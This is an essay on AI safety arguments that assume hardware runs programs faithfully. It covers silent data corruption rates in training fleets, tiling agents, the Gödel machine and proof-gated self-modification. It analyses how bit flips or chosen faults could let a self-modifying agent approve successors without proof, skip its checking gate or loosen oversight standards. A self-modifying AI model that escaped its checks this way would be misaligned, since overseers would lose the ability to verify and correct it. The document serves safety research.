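# Safety arguments that assume hardware faithfully executes the specified program

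## What is faithful execution, and how often does hardware fail at it?

A computer executes a program faithfully when the physical machine passes through the states specified by the program and a formal description of the hardware. Much work on AI safety assumes that this happens. Researchers prove theorems about agents that rewrite their own code, check software against a mathematical specification, infer a trained model's properties from its stored weights (the numbers set by training), and design reward signals that a learning system should be unable to corrupt. The results are directly about programs or data, and they apply to the physical machine only if its chips execute the program faithfully.

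Such arguments share one shape:

*If the hardware model H holds, then the system has safety property S.*

Most of the work in these safety arguments usually goes into showing that a system will behave safely if the hardware executes its program faithfully. The assumption about the hardware gets little attention. Mitra, Banerjee and colleagues (2025) write in *Silent Data Corruption by 10× Test Escapes Threatens Reliable Computing*, a paper from Google, that software engineers typically assume processors always work correctly during their lifetime. Google's own data show that this assumption no longer holds. When the hardware doesn't execute the program faithfully, the system may still behave safely, but the argument no longer gives a reason to believe that it will.

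### A hardware model in one instruction

A program is a list of instructions, and a specification states what the program should achieve, for instance "the output is the input list in ascending order". The instruction set is the fixed set of operations that a type of processor can perform, and a manual describes the effect of each. A hardware model is a mathematical version of that manual. It describes the machine's state, which consists of the contents of its memory, its registers (the few storage slots inside the processor) and its program counter, which holds the address of the next instruction. It also gives a rule for how each step changes that state, and a proof uses this rule in place of the physical machine.

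Take an instruction that adds register 1 to register 2 and puts the result in register 3. On a 64-bit machine whose instructions are four bytes long, the rule is:

- R3 becomes (R1 + R2) mod 2^64, so a sum too large for 64 bits wraps round to the bottom;
- the program counter goes up by 4;
- every other register and every memory cell keeps its value.

If register 1 holds 2 and register 2 holds 3, register 3 should end up holding 5. A proof also relies on the last line of the rule at every step, because everything the instruction does not mention must stay unchanged. If a memory cell changes by itself while the adder correctly produces 5, the hardware violates the model just as much as if the adder had produced 6.

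Let s₀ be the starting state and H the rule that produces each next state, so that s₁ = H(s₀), s₂ = H(s₁), and so on. Execution is faithful up to step T if, at every step t ≤ T, the charges and voltages in the machine, read as 0s and 1s, represent sₜ. Any departure from this, whatever the cause, is a fault. A typical safety proof shows that s₀ is safe and that H leads from safe states only to safe states, so a machine that executes H faithfully never reaches an unsafe one. A fault puts the machine in a state that H did not produce. The proof applies again from that state if it is safe, but otherwise guarantees nothing about what the machine does next.

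Digital circuits usually meet this standard because each logic gate turns a slightly off voltage into a clean high or low one, so small electrical disturbances die out instead of accumulating.

### How machines depart from the model

The textbook hardware fault is a random bit flip, in which a stored 0 becomes a 1, or the reverse, without any instruction to change it. This typically happens because a particle from a cosmic ray deposits charge in the circuit. Memory chips use error-correcting codes, which add extra bits that let the hardware detect and repair a small number of flips, but arithmetic circuits mostly lack this protection. *Syndrome Decoding for Silent Data Corruption in Quantized Integer GPU Arithmetic* (2026) traces one flip through the H100, a graphics processor (GPU) that many companies use to train AI models. The flip changes a bit of a 32-bit sum inside the multiplying logic,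 where no error-correcting code applies. The chip then writes the wrong sum to protected memory, where the error-correcting code preserves it as written. Engineers call this silent data corruption, meaning that the hardware produces a wrong result without raising an error signal.

Even memory with error correction can corrupt data undetected. *Safeguarding LLM Training at Scale* (Lei, Zheng et al., 2026), a study by ByteDance and Tsinghua University, reports a GPU whose memory changed one bit of a stored number between writing and reading without triggering the error correction. *SDCs in the Wild* (Zheng, Wang et al., 2026), by another ByteDance team, treats memory as protected by its error correction and looks for faults in the processing logic. That assumption probably holds in most cases, but it didn't for the GPU in the first study.

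The term "bit flip" doesn't cover everything that goes wrong. *The Anatomy of Silent Data Corruption* (2026) reports a simulation of faults in the individual logic gates of a production-class GPU, which took more than three million simulator hours. Some faults turned a result into zero, infinity, or the special value "not a number". Of the faults that flipped bits, most flipped more than one. A proof that a system tolerates any single flipped bit therefore doesn't prove that it tolerates any single fault.

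Unlike a stray particle, a defective processor causes errors repeatedly. *Silent Data Corruptions at Scale* (Dixit, Pendharkar and colleagues, 2021) describes the best-known case, at Facebook, now Meta. Files were going missing from a database because the software that unpacked them skipped any file whose size it computed as zero, and one machine was skipping files that were not empty. Engineers eventually traced the problem to one kind of calculation on a single core, core 59. When computing the whole-number part of 1.1 to the power 53, which is 156, the core returned 0 every time, but it correctly returned 142 for 1.1 to the power 52. The machine's logs showed no errors, and a program that never used the affected inputs could have run correctly on core 59.

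The cause of these defects is not entirely settled. Mitra and colleagues attribute them to manufacturing flaws that factory tests miss, some active from the first day and some emerging early in the chip's life. They do not expect ordinary ageing to be the cause. Zheng and colleagues examined 23 GPUs with confirmed defects and lean towards wear. Only a quarter of the errors had shown up in testing before the chips went into service, while 40% appeared around a year later, and the vendor's analysis suggested that electrical resistance had drifted under heavy use. The two groups studied different chips in different fleets, so their accounts may both be correct. Under either account, a machine that passed its tests can stop matching its hardware model within a year.

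A chip has a design error when the factory builds it exactly as designed but the design contradicts the manual. Unlike a manufacturing defect, which affects a single chip, a design error affects every chip of that model, so two of them can agree on the same wrong answer. Mitra and colleagues exclude design errors from their counts of defective chips.

A processor's maker also guarantees correct operation only within a range of voltage, temperature and clock speed. Outside that range, a signal may arrive too late for the next gate to use it. The addition rule above does not include temperature, yet silent faults can depend on temperature, voltage and frequency even in ordinary operation, according to Meta's (2025) account of how it keeps its AI hardware reliable.

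Finally, someone can cause faults by tampering. A person with access to the board can disturb the power supply at a moment they choose. In the Rowhammer attack, a program reads certain rows of memory so often that bits flip in adjacent rows. This requires no physical access. A chosen fault is one whose place or time someone or something selects.

### Why rounding is not a fault

Two fault-free computers can run the same program on the same numbers and get different answers. Processors store fractions in floating-point form, with a fixed number of significant digits and an exponent, and they round after every operation. Suppose a machine keeps three significant decimal digits and adds 100, 0.4 and 0.4. If it adds them in that order, 100 + 0.4 is 100.4, which rounds to 100, and adding the other 0.4 gives 100 again. If it adds the small numbers first, 0.4 + 0.4 is 0.8, and 100 + 0.8 is 100.8,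 which rounds to 101. Real processors keep more digits, so the same effect appears in later digits.

Each addition here obeyed the rounding rule. If the program specifies only the sum of three numbers and not the order of addition, both 100 and 101 are allowed answers. In the notation above, the rule now gives a set of permitted next states instead of just one, and a fault is a step to a state outside that set, such as one where the answer is 140.

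This matters a good deal on GPUs, where thousands of threads may contribute to one sum in whatever order they finish. Zheng and colleagues found that even a change in the network between machines alters the order of addition, and therefore the loss, the measure of error that training tries to reduce. Running one job on 128 healthy GPUs instead of 64 moved the loss by more than a faulty GPU did. When the specification leaves the order open, a wrong number can therefore be mistaken for a permitted one. Once the team fixed the order everywhere, healthy machines gave results identical to the last bit, so any difference between two runs was evidence of a fault. The time per training step changed by less than 0.01%.

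### Measured rates

In *Cores that don't count*, Hochschild, Turner and colleagues (2021) reported that Google had found processor cores that passed their factory tests and then made fleeting errors in computation. They therefore called it a fiction that computers are "fail-stop", the long-held engineering assumption that broken hardware crashes or hangs and somebody notices. In the same year, Dixit and colleagues reported that Facebook had run a large library of tests across hundreds of thousands of machines and found hundreds of bad processors, or roughly one bad machine in a thousand.

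Later fleet studies give a similar figure. Meta reports about one silent fault per thousand devices, compared with one per million for bit flips caused by radiation. It tests every machine during maintenance, every 45 to 60 days, runs quicker tests alongside live work, and infers further bad cores from patterns in software errors. By this count, silent faults are a thousand times as common as bit flips from cosmic rays, the usual example in discussions of the subject. But Meta's figure is a share of devices over an unspecified period, so we cannot use it to work out how likely a given computation is to go wrong.

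Mitra and colleagues estimate that about 5,000 chips per million are defective despite passing their factory tests, at least ten times the industry's target, and that about 1,000 per million silently corrupt data. Across eleven of Google's computing platforms, the silent-corruption figure ranges from 318 to 1,857 chips per million. These are lower bounds because a chip is counted only if a test exposes it. To measure how often defective chips fail, the team tested processors already known to be bad and found a median of 820,000 wrong outputs per billion chip-hours, or roughly one every 1,200 hours. For defective machine-learning accelerators, they built checks into thousands of real training jobs, covering 1% of the running time, and found a similar rate of 916,000 per billion chip-hours. The processor figure therefore does not look like an artefact of artificial tests.

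Companies that train large models have published their own figures. Google's *Gemini* (2023) reports that the company expected silent data corruption to affect training "every week or two". *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024), Meta's report on a model trained on up to 16,000 GPUs, attributes 6 of 419 unexpected interruptions over 54 days to silent data corruption, an average of one every nine days. It classes these six as suspected hardware problems, not confirmed ones. Because the report counts only interruptions, its figure would omit any corruption that nobody noticed.

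Google measured hardware corruption more directly when training *Gemini 2.5* (2025). Its training system immediately repeated any step whose metrics looked suspicious and compared checksums, short digests of the intermediate results, device by device. About 0.25% of steps were replayed, and 6% of those replays revealed hardware corruption. The system therefore found corruption in about one step in 6,700, with many thousands of chips working on each step. This is a lower bound, because an error that leaves the metrics looking normal never triggers a replay.

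*Training LLMs with Fault Tolerant HSDP on 100,000 GPUs* (Salpekar, Varma et al., 2026) describes a recurring Meta job on about 32,000 GPUs in which 37 interruptions, 5.5% of the total, were classed as "numerics/silent data corruption". The category also includes "not a number" errors, so the figure overstates silent corruption. Meta traced all 37 interruptions to seven host machines. In one case, 32 neighbouring parameters out of two trillion had suddenly jumped by more than ten million. Most hardware failures are much easier to notice. The same team expects a failure every 18 minutes on a cluster of 100,000 GPUs, nearly always of a kind that stops the work. *Architecting for Hardware Diversity* (2026), on Meta's adoption of training chips from a second maker, AMD, also lists silent data corruption among the problems that appeared at scale, but gives no count.

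Lei and colleagues provide the most informative numbers on training because they searched for corruption instead of waiting for visible problems. Their system checks selected computations during training and confirms suspected errors by comparing two executions of the same work. Over 35 million GPU-hours, it found 18 incidents on 13 faulty GPUs, all of which had passed stress tests before entering service. Only 3 of the 18 incidents had caused a visible training failure. Other checks found one more faulty GPU that the system had missed. The team also ran the manufacturer's diagnostic tests, which took hours, on eight machines with known faults, and the tests identified two.

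These studies count different things, but their rates are similar when converted to events per chip-hour. Llama 3's six interruptions come to one per 3.5 million GPU-hours, and ByteDance's 18 incidents to one per 1.9 million. Multiplying Google's share of bad processors by their median error rate gives one wrong output per 1.2 million chip-hours. Some of the agreement must be luck, because the Google figure treats a median as a mean and all of these companies remove bad chips as they find them. Still, one detected corruption per one to four million chip-hours seems a reasonable estimate for recent hardware. At that rate, a cluster of 100,000 chips would have one every 10 to 40 hours.

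For a single chip, the same average means more than a century between errors, but this is misleading because hardly any chip behaves like the average one. Nearly all chips almost never err, while about one in a thousand errs every seven weeks, at Google's median rate. Error rates also vary widely among defective chips. When Zheng and colleagues replayed the work that had exposed each defective GPU, the fraction of replays that went wrong ranged from one in a hundred million to all of them.

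### Four questions for a safety argument

How a hardware fault affects a safety argument depends on the argument, and four questions account for most of the variation. The simplest is whether the author states the assumption of faithful execution. Some authors write down their hardware model or list the processor among the things they trust. Others refer only to "the program" or "the agent" and don't mention that a machine has to run it.

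Safety arguments also differ in whether one fault voids the conclusion or only weakens it. A theorem that a system never enters a certain state covers every step, and a single unfaithful step can take the machine outside what the theorem covers. A claim that a system errs in at most 2% of cases is barely affected by one more wrong answer in a million. Many arguments fall between these two, and for them it matters whether the machine can return to a state where the reasoning applies again.

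Operators may not notice a hardware fault. A crash usually gives them a chance to step in, but 15 of ByteDance's 18 incidents produced no visible failure. Zheng and colleagues also found that defective GPUs looked the same as healthy ones in their error reports, performance counters and temperature readings. A safety argument that relies on someone noticing the fault is incomplete without an explanation of how they would.

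All the rates above describe accidental faults. If errors strike at random among two trillion parameters, the odds that one hits the few that matter for safety may be very small, so a low rate is reassuring. But a rate of one per million chip-hours is not reassuring if someone can choose which bit to flip and when. Core 59 is an intermediate case because its fault was accidental, but anyone who knew about it could have chosen inputs to trigger it.

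## Where do proofs about self-modifying agents rely on correct hardware?

The designers of an AI system that can rewrite its own code may prove the first version safe but never inspect the versions that follow. Some researchers have tried to cover all the versions with one proof. If the first agent approves only successors that share both its goal and its standard of approval, the goal should last through any number of rewrites. Such a proof relies heavily on faithful execution by the hardware, because every agent has to run correctly both when it acts and when it checks the next agent.

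The best-known attempt at a proof about self-modifying agents is *Tiling Agents for Self-Modifying AI, and the Löbian Obstacle*, a draft that Eliezer Yudkowsky and Marcello Herreshoff released in 2013 through the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a research non-profit. A tiling agent is one whose decision rule approves building successors that use the same rule, so the pattern repeats like tiles on a floor. MIRI's *New Research Page and Two New Articles* (2013) lists the paper's subject among the key open problems on the institute's agenda.

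### The tiling derivation

Yudkowsky and Herreshoff start with an agent, A1, in a small, deterministic world that it knows completely. A1 has a goal G, which every outcome either meets or fails. It also has a formal theory T, meaning a set of axioms and rules of inference strong enough for arithmetic, and it follows one rule:

*Take an action b only after proving in T that if A1 takes b, then G holds.*

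One thing A1 can do is build a second agent, A0, out of transistors. (The numbers run downwards, so the successor has the lower one.) A0 has the same goal and follows the same rule. Before building it, A1 must prove that doing so leads to G. Write □φ for "T proves φ". A1 would like to argue as follows:

1. By inspecting its design for A0, A1 establishes that A0 acts only on what it has proved. For every action b, if A0 takes b, then □(if A0 takes b, then G).
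2. What T proves is true. In particular, if □(if A0 takes b, then G), then it really is the case that if A0 takes b, then G.
3. So whatever A0 does, G holds.

Löb's theorem rules out step 2, even though A1 already relies on T for everything else. Under the theorem, if T is at least as strong as ordinary arithmetic and proves □φ → φ for some sentence φ, then T also proves φ. To see why, suppose T proves □φ → φ, and add the axiom "φ is false" to T. The enlarged theory then proves that T does not prove φ. It thereby proves its own consistency, because adding "φ is false" to T produces a contradiction only if T proves φ. But by Gödel's second incompleteness theorem, no consistent theory of this strength proves its own consistency. So the enlarged theory is inconsistent, which means that T proves φ.

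Now let φ be "if A0 takes b, then G". A1 can use step 2 for an action only if T already proves that this action leads to G. A1 would therefore have to verify in advance every action A0 might ever take. That would leave little reason to build A0, especially as a smarter agent whose choices A1 can't foresee. This problem is the Löbian obstacle. The paper offers some technical workarounds, but its authors found none of them satisfying. One gives each agent a slightly weaker theory than its builder's, so that the builder can prove the successor's theory sound, but some logical strength is then lost with every generation.

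### Where the transistors come in

The hardware assumption sits in step 1. What A1 inspects is a design, meaning an arrangement of transistors and the code they will run. The design implies that A0 acts only on proofs if every transistor switches as the hardware model says it should. With the hardware model H written in, the step becomes:

*If H holds and A0 takes b, then □(if A0 takes b, then G).*

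In the paper's opening set-up, A1 doesn't need to assume H separately. It can prove H because T contains a complete and correct description of the world, including the transistors. Nobody has such a description of a physical chip.

Hardware errors are a separate problem from the Löbian obstacle. Even with step 2 completely repaired, A0's proof checker might write a 0 for "no proof found", and a bit flip might turn it into a 1. A0 would then act on a proof that doesn't exist. The soundness of T wouldn't help, because T never proved anything about that action. Perfect hardware wouldn't repair step 2 either, because Löb's theorem is about what T can prove and applies equally to someone reasoning with pencil and paper.

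The derivation also relies, less obviously, on A1's own hardware. "Take an action only after proving" describes A1's behavior only if A1 runs faithfully. If a fault occurs while A1 is vetting a design, A1 may build an agent that it had no grounds to approve, and this agent may follow a different rule. The same can happen if A1 approves a good design but a bit changes while it writes A0's code. Such faults are worse than a fault in A0's ordinary conduct, which may cause only one bad action, because they can change every later generation. There is no reason to expect the damaged agent's successors to repair the damage.

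Yudkowsky and Herreshoff knew they were idealising. They describe A1's beliefs about A0 as beliefs about transistors that behave crisply, and late in the paper they use logic to describe a nearly deterministic part of the world, which includes the agent's own chips, and probabilities to describe the rest. In *Tiling Agents for Self-Modifying AI (OPFAI #2)*, his post introducing the paper, Yudkowsky concedes that first-order logic, the standard formal language of such proofs, fits most real environments poorly. He makes an exception for computer chips, which use energy to keep every 0 and 1 distinct and so have what he calls "thermodynamically expensive crisp variable states".

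Treating the hardware as deterministic is a fair physical approximation because faults are rare. But T cannot prove that A0 acts only on proofs from the premise that the hardware is nearly deterministic.

### Trust that survives a noisy transistor

A strict A1 that allows for hardware faults can't build anything. If there is any chance of a transistor error, T can prove at most that A0 very probably acts only on proofs. A1's rule requires a proof that G follows, so A1 refuses to build A0, even if A0 would be an exact copy of A1. A1 can avoid this by adopting H as an axiom, but then it reasons from a premise that is occasionally false, and it can't express how often the premise is false. Yudkowsky and Herreshoff therefore ask that an agent's trust in its successor survive tiny amounts of noise from transistor errors. A negligible chance of a fault should lower A1's confidence negligibly, not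 make it refuse to build A0.

They propose to solve this with probabilistic reflection, a principle they had developed with Paul Christiano and Mihály Bárász. Instead of a theory that proves or fails to prove each sentence, the agent has a function P that gives every sentence a probability, including sentences about P. The agent can't know its own probabilities exactly, because that would lead to a version of the liar paradox. Let L be the sentence "P(L) is less than 0.5". If the agent knows that it gives L a probability below 0.5, it knows that L is true and should give it probability 1. If the agent knows that it gives L a probability of 0.5 or more, it knows that L is false and should give it probability 0.

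The principle asks for slightly less. For any sentence φ and any rational numbers a and b:

*If a < P(φ) < b, then P("a < P(φ) < b") = 1.*

The agent is certain of its own probabilities to within any margin, however small, but never exactly. This prevents L from causing a contradiction. The agent gives L a probability of exactly 0.5 and knows that this probability is between 0.499 and 0.501, but remains unsure whether the probability is just below 0.5.

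The attraction for self-modification is that the same margin might also cover hardware errors. An agent that trusts its successor's probabilities only to within a small ε already allows for slight errors, so a transistor that fails with probability far below ε need not change its judgement. This was an unproved hope. The authors had proved that a P satisfying the principle exists, but their proof doesn't supply a program that computes it. They also hadn't proved that an agent reasoning with such a P would tile. By their own account, finding a basic decision rule for self-modifying probabilistic agents remained an open problem.

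A guarantee about averages can fail when something selects the cases to which the agent applies it. Yudkowsky and Herreshoff illustrate this with a coin that has already been flipped. An action pays one amount if the coin landed heads and another if it landed tails, and the two average $30 (the draft prints $25, an arithmetic error). A component that the agent doesn't trust has access to the result and suggests the action only when it pays the lower amount. Suppose the payoffs are $50 and $10, and the agent can get $20 for certain by declining. Each time the component suggests the action, the agent correctly calculates an average of $30, accepts, and receives $10.

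The same thing can happen with a checker on faulty hardware, and no component has to be hostile. A self-improving agent would probably screen a great many candidate successors and build the few that pass. Let g be the share of candidates that deserve to pass and q the share that pass only because of a fault. Then the share of approved successors that are bad is

*q / (g + q).*

If one candidate in a billion is a real improvement and faults make the checker wrongly approve one in a hundred billion, about 1% of the approved successors are bad. This share is much higher than the checker's error rate because the search discards nearly all the candidates that the checker judged correctly. The rarer good successors are, the larger the share of approvals that come from faults.

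### The Gödel machine's hardware axioms

Ten years before the tiling paper, Jürgen Schmidhuber made the hardware assumption explicit by writing it into the agent's own axioms. *Gödel Machines* (Schmidhuber, 2003) describes a program that may rewrite any part of itself, including the part that searches for proofs. It starts with an ordinary problem-solving routine and a proof searcher. The searcher generates candidate rewrites, called switchprogs, along with attempted proofs. When the searcher proves that running the current switchprog now yields higher expected utility than continuing to search, the machine runs it.

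To prove anything about its own future, the machine needs axioms that describe the chip it runs on. Schmidhuber represents the machine's whole internal state as a string of bits, s, and his hardware axioms specify how s changes from one clock cycle to the next. The example he writes out concerns the instruction pointer, which is another name for the program counter. It occupies the first 64 bits of s, and bit 65 indicates whether the program should jump to another address. For every time t between 1 and the end of the machine's life, and every n between 0 and 2^64 − 1 (not counting the end values), the axiom is:

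*If the pointer holds n at time t and bit 65 is 0, then the pointer holds n + 1 at time t + 1.*

The axiom has no exception for faults. If the pointer holds 1,000 and no jump is due, its next value must be 1,001. If a fault flipped the bit worth 1,024, the pointer would hold 2,025 instead, and the processor would continue from the wrong place in the program.

Schmidhuber's main theorem states that any rewrite the machine makes on the strength of such a proof is globally optimal, in the sense that running it has higher utility than waiting for the searcher to come up with something better. As a condition on the axioms, the theorem requires only that they be consistent. That is enough for a result about an abstract machine, but a description of a chip that never errs is perfectly consistent and also false. For a physical Gödel machine, the theorem shows that a rewrite is best according to the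 axioms, and one has to add that the axioms are true. (His axioms for reward take a similar step when they assume that only external input can change certain bits.)

Some details of the design make a single fault more damaging than it needs to be. The searcher can add to a proof only through a fixed set of instructions, such as one that appends an axiom and one that applies a rule of inference. Schmidhuber points out that these make it impossible to insert an incorrect theorem, so verifying a finished proof is trivial. The machine accordingly doesn't go back over the proof. It tests whether the last line has the form of a target theorem, which in simplified notation is

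*u(switch) > u(stay),*

where u is expected utility. Suppose the searcher has just proved that some rewrite would do harm, so that the last line is u(switch) < u(stay). In ASCII, the standard code for storing text, "<" is 00111100 and ">" is 00111110. They differ in one bit. If that bit flips while the line is in memory, the machine finds a target theorem where it had a proof of the opposite, and it rewrites itself for the worse.

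Schmidhuber also remarks that switchprog can only be called through this test. This also follows from the hardware axioms. A fault in the instruction pointer can send the processor straight to the first instruction of whatever switchprog is in memory, without a proof.

A third danger comes from an instruction called state2theorem, which reads part of the machine's memory and adds the contents to the proof as a theorem. This is useful because running a calculation is often the quickest way to learn its result, but it gives the machine a second source of theorems about its own memory, alongside the hardware axioms. Suppose three bits start as 010 and no instruction ever writes to them. The hardware axioms imply that they are still 010. If the last bit has flipped, state2theorem adds a theorem that they are 011. The machine can then prove a contradiction, and in classical logic anything follows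 from a contradiction, including a target theorem for any rewrite.

The searcher may or may not find such a proof, depending on how many steps it takes to derive the original value, and some memory cells would take very many. Still, the search tries short programs first, so a short proof that uses a contradiction could come up before a long one that doesn't. Schmidhuber saw a related risk, that part of the memory might change while the machine is reading it. He added a routine that first checks whether reading will alter those bits. The routine relies on what the code is supposed to do, so it can't predict a bit change that no instruction causes.

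Schmidhuber discusses faulty hardware in two short paragraphs near the end of the paper. He proposes extending the probability calculus, which the machine already uses for its environment, to the hardware itself. The proof verifier would then work only with statements "which are true with such and such probability", rather than theorems that are certain. He says this may be the most realistic approach, because any physical hardware is error-prone. He also notes that a prediction with a probability below 1 need not contradict an observation that goes against it, which deals with the third danger. If a machine predicts 010 with probability 0.999999 and then reads 011, the result is unlikely, but no absurd conclusion follows from it.

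A probabilistic Gödel machine may also be able to prove that checking the last line twice raises its expected utility, and so rewrite itself to do that, if its axioms include a realistic chance that a stored theorem changes before use. Schmidhuber doesn't mention this advantage or restate the optimality theorem for the probabilistic version, and two gaps would remain. The rewrite that adds the second check must itself pass the original test, which lacks that check. The machine's estimates are also only as good as its model of faults. An axiom giving each bit the same small, independent chance of flipping would be badly wrong about a processor like Facebook's core 59, which failed on the same inputs every time.

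The axioms also describe only the hardware the machine starts with. Schmidhuber suggests that a machine with a lifetime of a hundred years might prove that it is worthwhile to spend ten years building faster hardware. To rely on the new hardware, it would have to derive that hardware's behaviour from its axioms about the environment, and a mistake there would affect everything it later ran on it.

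### Faults over a million generations

Yudkowsky's post is explicit that proofs are not meant to provide a feeling of absolute safety. The aim is that the total probability of catastrophe "should not have a significant conditionally independent component on each self-modification". Suppose there is a 1% chance that the axioms shared by every agent in the chain are flawed. After a million generations that chance is still 1%, because either all of the proofs rest on a flaw or none do. A risk that each generation runs afresh behaves differently. If every self-modification has an independent chance ε of going wrong unnoticed, the chance that at least one of n goes wrong is

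*1 − (1 − ε)^n, which is close to 1 − e^(−nε) when ε is small.*

Random hardware faults are a risk of this second kind, and no proof from shared axioms removes them.

| Chance of an undetected fault per generation | After a million generations | After a billion generations |
|---|---|---|
| 10^-6 | 0.63 | almost 1 |
| 10^-9 | 0.001 | 0.63 |
| 10^-12 | 0.000001 | 0.001 |

The first row is plausible. At one detected corruption per one to four million chip-hours, an hour of vetting on a single chip goes wrong with a probability between 2.5 × 10^-7 and 10^-6. If the vetting took a thousand chips an hour, that probability would be up to one in a thousand, and the probability of at least one error in a chain of only a thousand generations could reach 0.63.

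These sums are pessimistic in one respect, because they count every corruption as a disaster. A random error in the middle of a proof search is much more likely to spoil a valid proof than to complete an invalid one, and a spoiled proof only delays the next generation. ε should therefore count only the faults that make an agent approve or build something it shouldn't. How much smaller that makes ε depends on the design, and a designer can't assume it is small, because in the Gödel machine a single bit separates "worse" from "better".

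The sums also assume that generations fail independently. Suppose one chip in a thousand is defective and a defective chip errs in one generation out of a thousand, so the average chance of a fault is 10^-6 per generation. If every generation runs on a freshly chosen chip, the probability of a failure within a million generations is 0.63, as before. If the whole chain runs on one chip, the probability is about 0.001, because the chain almost certainly fails if that chip is defective and never fails otherwise. Two chains with the same average fault rate can therefore differ in risk by a factor of more than 600.

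In *Artificial Intelligence as a Positive and Negative Factor in Global Risk* (2008), Yudkowsky writes that a formal proof with ten billion steps is as reliable as one with ten, and he suggests that an AI could use such proofs to keep its goals stable through a large number of self-modifications. The claim about reliability is true of a proof as a mathematical object, since a valid proof is valid however long it is. But a machine has to check the proof, because, as Yudkowsky himself says, people can't be trusted to check ten billion steps.

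At a million steps a second, checking ten billion steps takes just under three hours. At one corruption per million chip-hours, the chance of an error in that time is about three in a million, a billion times higher than for the ten-step proof. The long proof is therefore less reliable, but the machine is still far more reliable than a human reader, and for a single proof Yudkowsky's remark is close enough. The remark is less accurate for a defective chip, where at Google's median error rate the same check would go wrong about once in 430 attempts. If the agent needs a proof of this length for each of a million self-modifications, the expected number of corrupted checks is about three, even on average hardware.

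Yudkowsky's example is a chip with 155 million transistors, whose makers use formal proof because they can't patch it after manufacture. Such a proof can rule out errors in the design, but it can't show that a particular chip was made without defects.

### Later work on tiling and proof-carrying modification

Research since 2013 has made more progress on step 2 than on step 1. Abram Demski, who says he may be the only one of the original researchers still working on tiling, described a programme for it in his 2024 post *seeking collaborators*. In the comments, he writes that he has lost interest in the Löbian approach because probabilistic tiling results can be strong enough with "much less suspicious-looking solutions". He would rather prove safety properties of a whole system than have the system prove a safety condition for each action.

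Demski doesn't discuss hardware in the post. He is mostly concerned with what he calls logical uncertainty, where an agent can't finish a calculation and has to guess the answer. There is a limited tiling result for such agents, based on a method called logical induction, and he hopes to improve on it. An agent with faulty hardware, by contrast, has finished the calculation but can't be sure that its answer is the one the program would have produced. In principle, a probabilistic framework can represent both kinds of uncertainty, while a purely logical one can represent neither. Demski also wants to examine what happens when the assumptions of a tiling theorem "aren't precisely true", and faithful execution would be a natural assumption to start with.

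James Payor's 2025 post *Working through a small tiling result* returns to the logical version with a toy problem. A program must answer whether it would like some chocolate and whether it accepts another program as its successor. The aim is for every chain of successors to keep accepting chocolate. An obvious design accepts a successor after proving that all chains starting from it will keep accepting chocolate, but Löb's theorem prevents a program of this design from accepting itself.

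Payor changes what the program has to prove. Call a program good if it accepts the chocolate and every successor it accepts is provably good. (The definition can refer to itself because it does so only inside "provably".) Let the program accept exactly those successors that it can prove good. To accept itself, it has to prove that it accepts the chocolate, which it does by construction, and that every successor it accepts is provably good. The second proof is immediate, because accepting a successor just means having proved it good. In effect, the program shows that each future successor will come with its own proof, instead of showing in advance that all future proofs are trustworthy.

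Payor notes that the idea is at least 13 years old and calls the solution brittle. The program still can't trust its own theory in general, and concluding that the whole chain accepts chocolate requires assuming from outside that the theory proves only truths. He doesn't mention hardware, and the set-up has no place for it, because his programs are sentences of logic that are either true or false. On a physical machine, the new design would have the same weakness as the old one. Safety depends on a new proof in every generation, and in each generation a fault could produce an approval without a proof.

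A commenter on the post proposed allowing generation n to fail with probability at most εₙ, with the εₙ chosen so that the product of all the terms (1 − εₙ) stays close to 1. This works if the sum of the εₙ is finite and small. With εₙ = 0.01/2^n, for example, the total chance of failure never exceeds 1%, however long the chain. But each generation must then be half as likely to fail as the last, and the thirtieth can fail with a probability of only about one in a hundred billion. No fixed type of chip improves this way, so the agents would have to keep adding more checking. Payor agreed that in a realistic setting one may want high probability in place of proof, but he asked what reason anyone has to trust the probabilities. Companies have measured accidental hardware faults across large fleets, which partly answers his question, but the measurements don't cover chips that a future agent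 might design.

*Utility-Learning Tension in Self-Modifying Agents* (2025) presents a different kind of theory, about agents that learn from data. It includes the physical substrate among the things an agent may change about itself, but such a change matters only through its effect on the set of hypotheses the agent can learn. The paper proposes that an agent accept a modification only if it improves performance on held-out data by a fixed margin and keeps the flexibility of the hypothesis set below a cap. Under these conditions, the agent's true error rate falls with each accepted step. The theory doesn't account for a chip that computes the performance score wrongly, because this fault leaves the hypothesis set unchanged, but the wrong score could let a bad modification through. The damage would be milder than in a logical proof, because statistical guarantees of this type already allow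 some chance of failure, and a small fault rate adds a little to it.

Amin (2026), in *A Rational Defense of Reasonable Reflection*, describes a design closer to something engineers could build. It has three parts: the system being modified, a proposer that suggests changes together with proofs, and a small trusted gate that checks the proofs. The proposer can be a person, a search procedure or a language model, and nobody has to trust it. In her main example, the system is a stack of interpreters, programs that run other programs, in which each level can redefine how the level below works. One modification gives a meaning to expressions that start with a number, so that (2 3 4) multiplies the numbers and yields 24. The gate accepts it because a machine-checked proof shows that everything that worked before still works, so (+ 1 2) is still 3. The gate rejects a change that would double every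 numerical result, because no such proof exists.

Amin doesn't discuss hardware, but the design reduces how much computation has to execute faithfully. A language model might run for thousands of GPU-hours to produce a proposal, with several silent errors along the way. If those errors corrupt the proof, the gate rejects it, as long as the gate itself runs correctly. The gate runs for a much shorter time, so there are fewer chances for an error to affect its check. This improves on the Gödel machine, which accepts each proof because of how the searcher built it.

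In the stack of interpreters, the rule for applying a function is stored in an ordinary memory cell. Programs can overwrite the cell with a particular command, which the gate intercepts, but a bit flip in the cell changes the rule without any command. The system then has a modification that nobody proposed and the gate never checked. The gate itself can also be modified if another gate one level up approves the change, and a single wrong approval there could loosen the standard for everything below.

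Other researchers are extending such proofs to the machine code that processors execute. *Smocq Formal Verification of Self Modifying Code* (2026) presents a tool for machine-checked proofs about programs that overwrite their own instructions, even parts of single instructions. It demonstrates the tool on a toy program and sketches how the same approach would apply to a hot patcher, software that repairs a running program. According to its abstract, the tool has a small trusted computing base, the set of components that a guarantee depends on but doesn't check. The abstract doesn't explicitly mention hardware, but a proof about machine code needs a model of what each instruction does, and self-modifying code requires unusual detail in that model. On ARM processors, for instance, a program that overwrites its own instructions may have to clear the processor's temporary copy of the old ones,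 or the old ones may run again. A hardware model that omits this behavior would be wrong even about a chip that works correctly.

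## What do formally verified programs assume about the machine?

Unlike the tiling agent and the Gödel machine, which exist only on paper, formally verified software is in everyday use, and a computer has checked its proofs step by step. Some of its developers publish a list of what their proofs depend on, so the hardware assumption is unusually easy to find.

### How a refinement proof works

Many of these proofs are refinement proofs, which show that the specification allows every behaviour of the implementation (the code). The implementation can have fewer behaviours than the specification allows. For example, if the specification lets a scheduler pick any waiting task, code that always picks the oldest one is a refinement of it.

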